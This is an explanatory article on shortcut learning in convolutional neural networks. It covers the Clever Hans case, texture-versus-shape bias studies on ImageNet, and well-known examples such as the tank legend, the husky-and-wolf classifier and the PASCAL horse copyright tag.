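# Shortcut learning in convolutional neural networks: the evidence, and how much is known about what governs it

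## What a shortcut is and how one is detected

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve its task with a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Much of the research on it concerns convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise things in images. A network that learns from ordinary photographs of cows may depend on the grass, since most of those cows stand on it. It then does well on similar photographs but fails to recognise a cow at the beach. The grass is the shortcut, and the animal's appearance is the core feature, meaning the property the designers wanted the network to use.

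### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered the same problem with a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and seemed to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported testing a horse, Hans, with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them for Hans to tap out. Hans was correct in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number on the card, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present had seen the card. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not.

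The cue was posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up, too slightly for most observers to notice, and he stopped. Hans could not count, but his method worked almost perfectly whenever he could see a questioner who knew the answer, so no number of further demonstrations under those conditions would have exposed it.

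### How a convolutional network works

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, say 5 by 5, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products, and writes the sum into a new grid, usually after replacing negative sums with zero. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture, and if the picture shifts, the pattern of responses shifts with it. Each later layer applies its own filters to the grids produced by the layer before it.

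Most networks also shrink the maps from layer to layer. They may do this by pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average, or by moving the filter two pixels at a time. As a result, each unit in a higher layer draws on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field. With three layers of 5-by-5 filters that move in steps of two, the receptive field grows from 5 pixels across to 13 and then 29. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which averages each final map to a single number and discards the layout. A last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers and converts the scores into probabilities.

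Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

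This procedure treats a weight change that improves the detection of grass the same as one that improves the detection of cows, if both lower the loss equally. The push on the correct class's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it fades as the network grows confident. Once one cue is enough for confident, correct predictions, training does little to add a second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes cross-entropy as encouraging networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

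### Four kinds of decision rule

The same paper gives the most widely used definition of a shortcut. It treats a trained network as a decision rule that maps images to labels, and sorts the possible rules by the tests they pass. Its running example is a made-up task in which the network must tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

1. Some rules fail even on the training images. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is one, because both shapes contain white pixels.
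2. Overfitting rules get the training images right but fail on new images from the same source. Researchers check for this with an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"), usually by setting aside a random part of the data before training.
3. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test as well, and fail only an o.o.d. or "out-of-distribution" test, on images that differ from the training data in some systematic way.
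4. The intended rule passes all of these tests.

A standard benchmark score comes from an i.i.d. test, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. In the toy task, at least three rules would do equally well on such a test. A network could classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars, or by position, since stars and moons always appear in different parts of the training images.

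Shape is the right answer only because people expect it to be. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort the pictures by layout would call position the core feature and object to a network that used shape. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers want and where they mean to use the network, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

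Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" more often describes accidents of a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" describes features that a model easily comes to rely on. The distinction is useful because a dataset may contain a spurious correlation that no network uses. An animal's surface texture, by contrast, is not an accident of the dataset, but a network that relies on texture alone may still mistake a hairless cat for an elephant.

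### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built the toy task and trained two networks on it. Each image was 200 by 200 pixels. Half of the 4,000 training images showed a star somewhere in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the other half showed a moon somewhere in the top left or bottom right. In the 2,000 test images, either shape could appear anywhere.

One network was fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 units and a separate weight from every pixel to every unit in the first layer. It scored 100% in training and 51.0% on the test images, where guessing would give 50%. It could have classified every training image by position alone, by adding up the brightness in two quarters of the canvas and subtracting the brightness in the other two. Because such a network shares no weights between positions, what it learns about stars in the top right doesn't directly help it recognize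 stars in the top left, where the training images had only moons.

The convolutional network had three layers of 5-by-5 filters followed by global average pooling, and it scored 100% on both sets. Its filters respond to a star the same way wherever it lies, and the averaging then discards the location of the response, so the last layer receives practically the same numbers for a star in the top left as for one in the top right. Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that this design prevents the shortcut.

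Most convolutional networks pad the border of the image with zeros or copied pixels so that filters can operate at the edge, and the border then acts as a landmark for telling position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) argues that networks exploit the border to learn filters that respond only at particular places, and that large receptive fields carry this effect far into the image. Global average pooling does not reliably remove the position information. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network based on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, to name the cell. The network was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells, even though its last step was a global average, because it used different channels (the separate response maps) for different places. Padding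 appears to be essential to this, since the same group found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) that networks without it do not encode position.

*CNNs Can Learn To Be Invariant To Translation* cites a result that seems to conflict with this, in which Blything and colleagues found that global average pooling made VGG16, an older 16-layer network, perfectly invariant to position. The two findings probably come from testing different things. Islam and colleagues showed that a network can report location when trained to. Tests of invariance usually train a network to recognise objects in one place and then move them, which shows whether it uses location without being trained to. The toy network had a receptive field of 29 pixels, so a unit could cover both a shape and the border only if the shape was close to the edge. Position would therefore have been a poor cue for it even with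 padding.

The perfect score also doesn't prove that the convolutional network recognised shapes. It could have relied on the amount of white in the image, which doesn't change when a shape moves and which is natural to measure by averaging a response map over the whole canvas. A test with randomised sizes would show which of the two the network used.

### Ways to detect a shortcut

The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to remove or scramble the suspected cue, as in randomising the position of the stars, and see whether accuracy falls. This works only if the experimenter suspects the right cue. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats in an Oxford laboratory that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were in fact smelling the paint.

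The cue also has to be removed completely. Before Pfungst obtained large blinders, he used small ones, and in 39 of 108 tests he could not tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful tests, compared with 24% of the tests in which he certainly saw nothing. Anyone who counted the doubtful tests as blind, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans could answer about half the questions correctly without help.

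The opposite error can also occur, because an edited image may look so unlike the training data that accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the cue. Pfungst controlled for this by having Hans wear the large blinders in both conditions. Hans still answered well when the questioner stepped into view, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Experiments on images need a comparable control, such as an equally heavy edit that leaves the cue in place.

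A conflict test makes the core feature and the shortcut point to different answers. Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted to 20. Hans tapped 20, and 26 tests of this kind gave similar results. For images, the experimenter might paste a cow onto a beach in a task where beaches normally appear with camels. The result is easy to interpret and to compare with people's answers, but it shows only which cue determines the answer, not how much each contributes. A network that relies on the background only slightly more than on the animal could choose the answer that matches the background every time. Conflict images are also unusual, and a network may weigh the cues differently on them than on images where the cues agree.

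Measuring accuracy by subgroup requires no new images. The researcher divides an ordinary test set by both label and cue, so that cows on grass form one group and cows elsewhere another. Suppose that 95 of 100 cows stand on grass. A network that detected only grass would find 95% of the cows but none of the five others. Accuracy on each group would show this failure, which the overall average hides. However, somebody has to label the cue in every image, and the group that matters most is usually the smallest, so its accuracy is a noisy estimate. A low score can also have other causes. The cows off grass may be further from the camera, or the network may have seen too few of them to learn what they look like.

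All three methods test for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Heatmaps are meant to work without a prior suspicion. They colour each pixel of an image by its estimated influence on the network's decision, so bright grass under a dull cow would suggest that the network relies on the grass. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would alert a user who did not know what to look for. They tested heatmaps, explanations that score human-named concepts, and explanations that rank the training images that most influenced a decision.

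None of the explanation methods tested was effective when the artefact was unknown, and the problem was worst for artefacts with no visible location, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also raised false alarms about models that did not use the artefact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for all types of explanation in the same setting, with the cue unknown, and is more positive, with a subtitle stating that some of them "may be effective". It seems reasonable to use heatmaps to identify possible shortcuts and then confirm them with one of the other methods, but a clean-looking heatmap is weak evidence that a network takes no shortcut.

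### Predictivity and availability

These methods estimate reliance, the degree to which a network's decisions follow a given cue, but they do not explain it, and each study measures it differently. The obvious explanation is predictivity, which is how often the cue alone indicates the correct label in the training data. If 95% of cows and hardly any other animals stand on grass, grass is highly predictive, and even an ideal statistician with the same photographs would give it some weight. Shortcut bias is reliance beyond that statistician's weighting, and it needs a further explanation.

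How well a feature predicts the label does not fully explain whether a network uses it, as the stars and moons show. Shape and position were both perfect predictors. In *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient, Jacobsen and two of his co-authors write that there is therefore no reason to expect a network to prefer one to the other. The training data give no such reason, but one network relied on position and the other did not, even though both were trained on the same 4,000 images, so something other than the data made the difference.

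Hermann and colleagues define a cue's availability as how easily a network can extract and use it, as distinct from how well it predicts the label. For instance, a background that fills most of the picture may be more available than the small animal in front of it. In their experiments, networks could favor a sufficiently available cue over a more predictive one.

A shortcut's predictivity and availability are defined separately but are harder to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity function between inputs that describes how very wide networks learn. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the true label, the measured availability also rose. An experimenter who builds the images can vary one property and hold the other fixed, but with natural photographs,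 high measured availability may partly reflect predictivity.

In 70 tests, Pfungst varied the distance between Hans and the questioner. The upward jerk of the questioner's head was an equally reliable signal to stop at every distance, but it was harder to see from farther away. Hans responded accurately up to three and a half metres, got about a third of his answers right between four and four and a half, and none beyond that. Pfungst therefore knew that distance reduced Hans's accuracy, and roughly by how much. A photograph of a cow contains grass, hide, outline and sky at once, each with its own predictivity and availability. What determines which of them a network uses?

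## Texture and shape in networks trained on ImageNet

A network could recognise a cow in a photograph by the texture of its hide or by its outline. In some tests, networks could still classify images after an algorithm had scrambled the overall layout, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the outlines but have no surface texture. These results did not fit what many researchers had expected. As most people would, they expected networks to go mainly by the outline, with early layers detecting edges, later layers detecting parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognising whole objects.

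In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on conflicting texture and shape cues. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was then the usual training set for image recognition.

### The cue-conflict test

The group started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has little texture of its own, so the group used pictures filled with bottles. They used only photographs that all four networks in the test classified correctly. A network that failed to recognise the cat in a mixed image could therefore recognise the same cat in an ordinary photograph.

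Style transfer produced the mixed images by adjusting the pixels of an image step by step to meet two targets. A trained network's responses at each location should resemble its responses to the cat photograph, which keeps the outlines in place. The correlations between the network's channels, taken over the whole image, should resemble those for the elephant skin. These correlations ignore location, so they carry over the look of the skin but not its layout. The result is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, gave one such image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three guesses.

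The group made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, and left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same. Ten of the 97 participants in the study's nine experiments took this test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. In the instructions, the group did not mention shape or texture and told participants that no answer was right or wrong.

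The result of a cue-conflict test is usually a single number, the shape-bias score. If $S$ answers match the shape and $T$ answers match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}.$$

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 follow the shape, 600 follow the texture and 200 follow neither. Its score is 200/800, or 25%, because answers that follow neither cue are excluded. A network that followed the shape on 25 images, the texture on 75 and neither on the other 900 would also score 25%.

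People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet (the oldest of the four networks), 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people were told to answer by texture and ignore shape, but still showed a substantial shape bias. Networks much deeper, wider or smaller than these four were also biased towards texture, as was one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

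In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along an object's silhouette and left the background white, instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape. The networks' preference for texture was weaker than before, but the group considered these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

### Training on stylised images

The preference for texture could come from the design of the networks or from the photographs they were trained on. To find out which, the group created Stylized-ImageNet by re-rendering every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Objects roughly keep their outlines but lose their original textures, so texture hardly predicts the label any more.

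BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that see an image only through small windows. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the right label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on the stylised images, it did so for only 10.0%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0% in the same two tests. Small patches are therefore enough to recognise most ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not most stylised ones.

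Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape-bias score of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so a convolutional network can classify by shape. The network trained on stylised images also transferred better to the other kind of image. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, while the network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylised images. The comparison is uneven, though, because the stylised training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

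With the new cue, accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only the network's first guess, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets and then briefly on ImageNet alone raised it to 76.7%, and this network was also better at locating objects in a separate test.

Geirhos and colleagues also credited the network's reliance on shape with making it more robust. The network trained on stylised images coped better with added noise, altered contrast and nearly every other distortion they tried, apart from blur. On a standard benchmark of 15 image corruptions, however, its error index was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the index to 69.3, so seeing a greater variety of images may have helped more than a high shape-bias score did.

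### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, began by testing whether networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The cleanest comparison used large letters built out of small copies of another letter, because the "shape" and the "texture" then differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. Texture is therefore not always easier to learn, so something about ImageNet or the usual way of training on it must favour texture.

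One cause is random cropping. Standard training shows the network random pieces of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of the original and are stretched to full size. A piece of a cow shows hide but often no recognisable outline, which makes shape a less dependable cue. Training on crops from the centre of the photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 19.5% to 28.4%, and raised the scores of three other networks by 5 to 9 points.

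Changing the colours of the training images at random, blurring them or adding noise also helped, since all three make surfaces less reliable. Hermann and colleagues then added these changes one after another, applying each to half the images at first:

| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
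| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to 75% of images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

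The last two networks favour shape even though their training included no paintings. Answers that matched the shape more than tripled over the series, so the rise in the score reflects better recognition of shape as well as less reliance on texture. The score leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which were about 40% of the standard network's answers (first row).

The training objective had a smaller effect. The researchers compared ordinary training on class labels with several methods that don't use them, then fitted new final layers to ImageNet's labels so that every network could be tested in the same way. A ResNet-50 scored 21.9% with ordinary training, 32.3% when trained to tell whether a photograph had been turned on its side or upside down, and 37.0% with SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same photograph. Another method lowered the score to 14.4%.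 However, SimCLR alters its images with crops, colour changes and blur, and ordinary training with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training probably came from the alterations.

The network's score for rotated photographs rose by ten points mainly because it had become worse at recognising textures. Its answers by texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while its answers by shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score for this reason in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, pointing out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

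Architecture had the least effect on shape bias in the direct comparison. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights neighbouring positions by their content, lowered the shape-bias score from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no higher as a group than ordinary designs. Among 16 strong ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher scores, but in the table accuracy falls as the score rises, so the score does not reliably predict accuracy.

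Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. Their results support this for the factors they varied. But cropping and colour changes are easy to alter by a lot, and they tried few alternatives to convolution. Experiments from 2026 on early exposure to reliable texture also concern the training data.

A network may also contain information about shape that its decisions don't use. The same researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image from the responses inside a trained network. At the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, the classifier was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy for texture was higher, at 80.9%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, accuracy was higher for shape (77.9%) than for texture (65.6%). Accuracy for shape dropped in the final layers of both networks, which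 means that much of the information about shape is lost just before the decision.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original study, arguing that cue-conflict images favour texture. Style transfer carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and spreads them across the background as well as the object, so cues to the texture category cover more of the image. This argument fits the weaker preference for texture in the cut-out silhouettes, where the background stayed white. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the silhouette icons on the answer screen nudged people towards shape.

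Their more basic objection is that a forced choice reveals which cue wins a conflict, and a network may depend heavily on a cue that would lose one. They therefore remove one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains:

- To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffle them. A grid of 3 by 3 breaks up the overall outline, or global shape, and a grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel, which they call local shape.
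- To reduce texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they convert the image to shades of grey.

They gave the test to 20 people and 12 networks, using 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories. The participants chose from a list of names instead of icons. The figures below show accuracy on altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

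| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional design | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
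| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Every network lost the most accuracy when local shape in the images was disrupted. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the images were cut into small squares and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with stronger augmentation and longer schedules more than doubled the 28% figure. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 remained as fragile as the basic ResNet-50 despite elaborate training, so training methods do not fully explain the differences in robustness.

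The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with the global shape of an object, and breaking up the global shape did only modest harm to the basic ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested. Geirhos and colleagues also defined texture broadly enough to include a crowd of bottles, although each bottle has a shape, so some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would have counted as texture in the earlier study. In both studies, a network can recognize an object from small pieces of it and makes little use of how they fit together.

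A second experiment applied the method to 15 datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images, using ResNet-50 throughout. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape again reduced accuracy the most. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture greatly lowered accuracy on all five satellite and aerial datasets, while disrupting shape did less harm there than on everyday photographs. That seems sensible, since a field or a housing estate is largely a repeated pattern with no characteristic outline, which arguably makes texture the core feature of these images.

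Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of ImageNet classes. Zebra, stone wall, spider's web and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

### How much damage each change does

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, so no filter removes one completely or without affecting the others. Their changes to the images may also introduce artefacts. To estimate how much the edges of the shuffled squares reduce accuracy, they drew the same grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffling. Broken shapes evidently matter, but the lines accounted for a large part of the loss. ConvNeXt V2 lost only 9% of its accuracy from the lines.

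Another limit they mention is that modern training for several of the networks included images with patches erased or pasted in from elsewhere, which resembles shuffling. Part of these networks' better performance may come from training on cut-up images.

The comparison also depends on how strong each change is. By the group's measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of its shape. So a network that used both cues equally could be expected to perform worse on shuffled images than on filtered ones.

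Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They argue that percentages of remaining shape and texture are not comparable in the first place. Moving a photograph five pixels to one side sharply lowers its shape measurements, though anyone can still see what it shows. They instead estimate how much harder a change makes it to tell the categories apart. A fixed procedure, separate from the networks under test, turns each image into a list of numbers and computes

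$$J = \frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}}.$$

The damage done by a change is $1 - J_{\text{changed}}/J_{\text{clean}}$. If $J$ fell from 4 to 3, for instance, the damage would be 0.25. The researchers then compared texture and shape suppression at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from suppressing texture, which reverses the order that Burgert and colleagues found.

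The reversal may come from the different image changes Jiang and colleagues used rather than from matching the damage. They replaced the shuffled squares with a smooth warping of the image, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur, which damages outlines more. Before they matched the damage, four of their five networks already lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Burgert and colleagues had tried the same kind of blur and still found shape more important, so the change from shuffling to warping probably accounts for much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues say that their result holds only for these image changes, networks and photographs, and for their way of measuring damage. Blur also removes high spatial frequencies (fine detail of every kind), which some accounts take to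 be the real basis of the texture preference.

Kim and colleagues question both methods and particularly criticize the original images. They asked 88 people to identify the cues in samples from the cue-conflict set and from their own new set. For the cue-conflict images, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The near-perfect shape bias that people showed in 2018 may therefore be partly due to textures they could not make out.

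Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images and records how highly the network ranks the correct label among all its classes. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's performance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the new test takes its shapes from categories such as clocks and its textures from others such as strawberries, and the two never conflict within an image. It therefore measures a third quantity, how well a network recognises each cue in isolation.

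*The Shape of Events* (2026) treats the methods as complementary. It reports that a newly trained model favoured shape in the cue-conflict test and also lost accuracy faster than its baseline as images were cut into smaller squares and shuffled. It describes this as a shift of preference towards shape but does not claim that the model relies less on texture.

Cue-conflict and suppression tests can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a network gives each category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching outline, then chooses the category with the most points, provided it has at least 1.5. It classifies a cow's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, by 3 points to 2. The same happens with every such image, so its shape-bias score is 0%, which indicates total dependence on texture. If someone instead blurs the hide of an ordinary cow until it provides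 no points, the outline still provides 2, and the network still classifies the image as a cow. It also does so if someone scrambles the outline, because the hide provides 3. The suppression test therefore indicates no dependence on either cue.

A shortcut can fail because its cue is missing or because the cue is misleading. Suppression experiments test for the first failure by removing the cue, and cue-conflict experiments test for the second by making the cue point to the wrong class. Networks of the ResNet-50 generation clearly made errors when texture was misleading, but how badly they did without texture depends on the filter used to remove it and the comparison the researchers chose. Whether these networks relied on texture, the shortcut they are known for, therefore depends on which kind of failure counts as reliance.

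## Backgrounds, snow and photographers' tags

Texture is part of the object, but in the most repeated examples of shortcut learning the cue is outside it, such as the weather, snow or a copyright tag at the edge of the photograph. These examples are weaker evidence about convolutional networks than their fame suggests, because the tank story is probably a legend, researchers deliberately built a bad wolf classifier, and the convolutional network in the horse study did not use the tag. Better evidence comes from wildlife cameras and from experiments that swap backgrounds.

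### The tank detector

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. In a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, the researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. The network learned from half of the photographs and classified the other half perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

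Yudkowsky added that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many retellings, reports that years of searching also turned up no original source, and concludes that the events probably never happened. The retellings contradict each other. In some, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. The cue the network used is sometimes the clouds, sometimes the angle of the shadows, and sometimes a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. A 1992 version, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a "legend".

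The essay's best guess is that the story began with a question computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin later recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks and objecting that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. His objection was a conjecture, and according to the essay, the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem. The story clearly illustrates how a shortcut can pass an i.i.d. test, but it is not evidence that any network took one.

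### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then passed each photograph through the early layers of Inception, a convolutional network that Google had already trained. The only part they trained themselves was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number from those layers by a weight and adds up the results.

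On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This is unsurprising, because snow predicted the training labels perfectly and, with only 20 training photographs, it is hard to learn what distinguishes two similar animals. Using features from early layers makes this harder, since those layers respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour.

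The experiment tested how people judged the classifier. Ribeiro and his co-authors showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the paper's new method, which fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate which regions of the image supported it. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

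The study tested the explanations under favourable conditions. Snow is a visible part of the picture, both errors were clues to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw the explanations. Every student was shown them, so the study can't separate their effect from that of a second look at the photographs. Adebayo and colleagues got much worse results with cues that were harder to see and users who did not know what to look for.

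The example soon changed as people retold it. A 2017 article quoted in the tank essay describes a neural network that learned on its own to recognise wolves by snow and dogs by grass, and doesn't mention that anyone had arranged the photographs.

### The horse tag

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object, have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Nobody planted the tags, and they went unnoticed for almost a decade.

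Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on this benchmark. One used Fisher vectors, an older method without a neural network. It measures edge patterns all over the image with a fixed formula, summarises them statistically for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, which the group trained further on PASCAL photographs. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a score for ranking the horse photographs above the rest) of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

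Heatmaps showed how the two classifiers differed. The researchers made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for "horse" and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed, until every pixel has a share. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the largest share in some photographs fell on the photographer's tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, this classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as "horse". The convolutional network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed without the tag.

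The edits show that the older classifier could depend on the tag, but not how much the tag contributed to its accuracy. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. The group clustered the heatmaps and found that the classifier also recognised horses by the hurdles at riding events and sometimes by the horse and rider themselves. It made a similar error with boats, which it detected mainly by the water below them. The convolutional network used the boat's outline, and still found evidence of a boat in a photograph of a shipwreck on land.

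Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector method keeps separate numbers for each part of the image, which makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The network had also been trained earlier on many more animals, since ImageNet includes classes such as zebra and sorrel, a kind of horse. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because the two classifiers differed in design, in earlier training and in which edition of the PASCAL photographs they were trained on.

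The network had learned its own shortcut. It needed square images, so the researchers padded the photographs by repeating the pixels along their borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only after clustering the heatmaps. This example is more relevant to convolutional networks than the better-known one of the photographer's tag.

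### Camera traps at new locations

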